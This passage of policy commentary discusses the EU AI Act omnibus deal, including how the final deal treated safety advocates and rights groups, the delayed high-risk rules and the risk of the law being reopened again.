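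The outcome favoured the safety advocates' provisions over the rights groups', but there is no sign that anyone traded one for the other. The Commission had aimed the omnibus at high-risk systems from the start, and no safety group is on record asking for the delay. Rights groups also won something. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by ECNL, a group that defends civil-society organisations, notes that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous changes. The final deal kept fundamental rights assessments and banned apps that make fake nude images of people. But those assessments apply to high-risk systems, so most will presumably have to wait for the delayed rules.

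EDRi and its allies warned that the omnibus sets a precedent for reopening laws before they take full effect. Safety advocates have good reason to worry about that too, because more companies will have an incentive to lobby for "simplification" as more models pass the Act's compute threshold. If the Commission reopens the rules for those models next, the safety groups will need help from the organisations that fought the omnibus without them.
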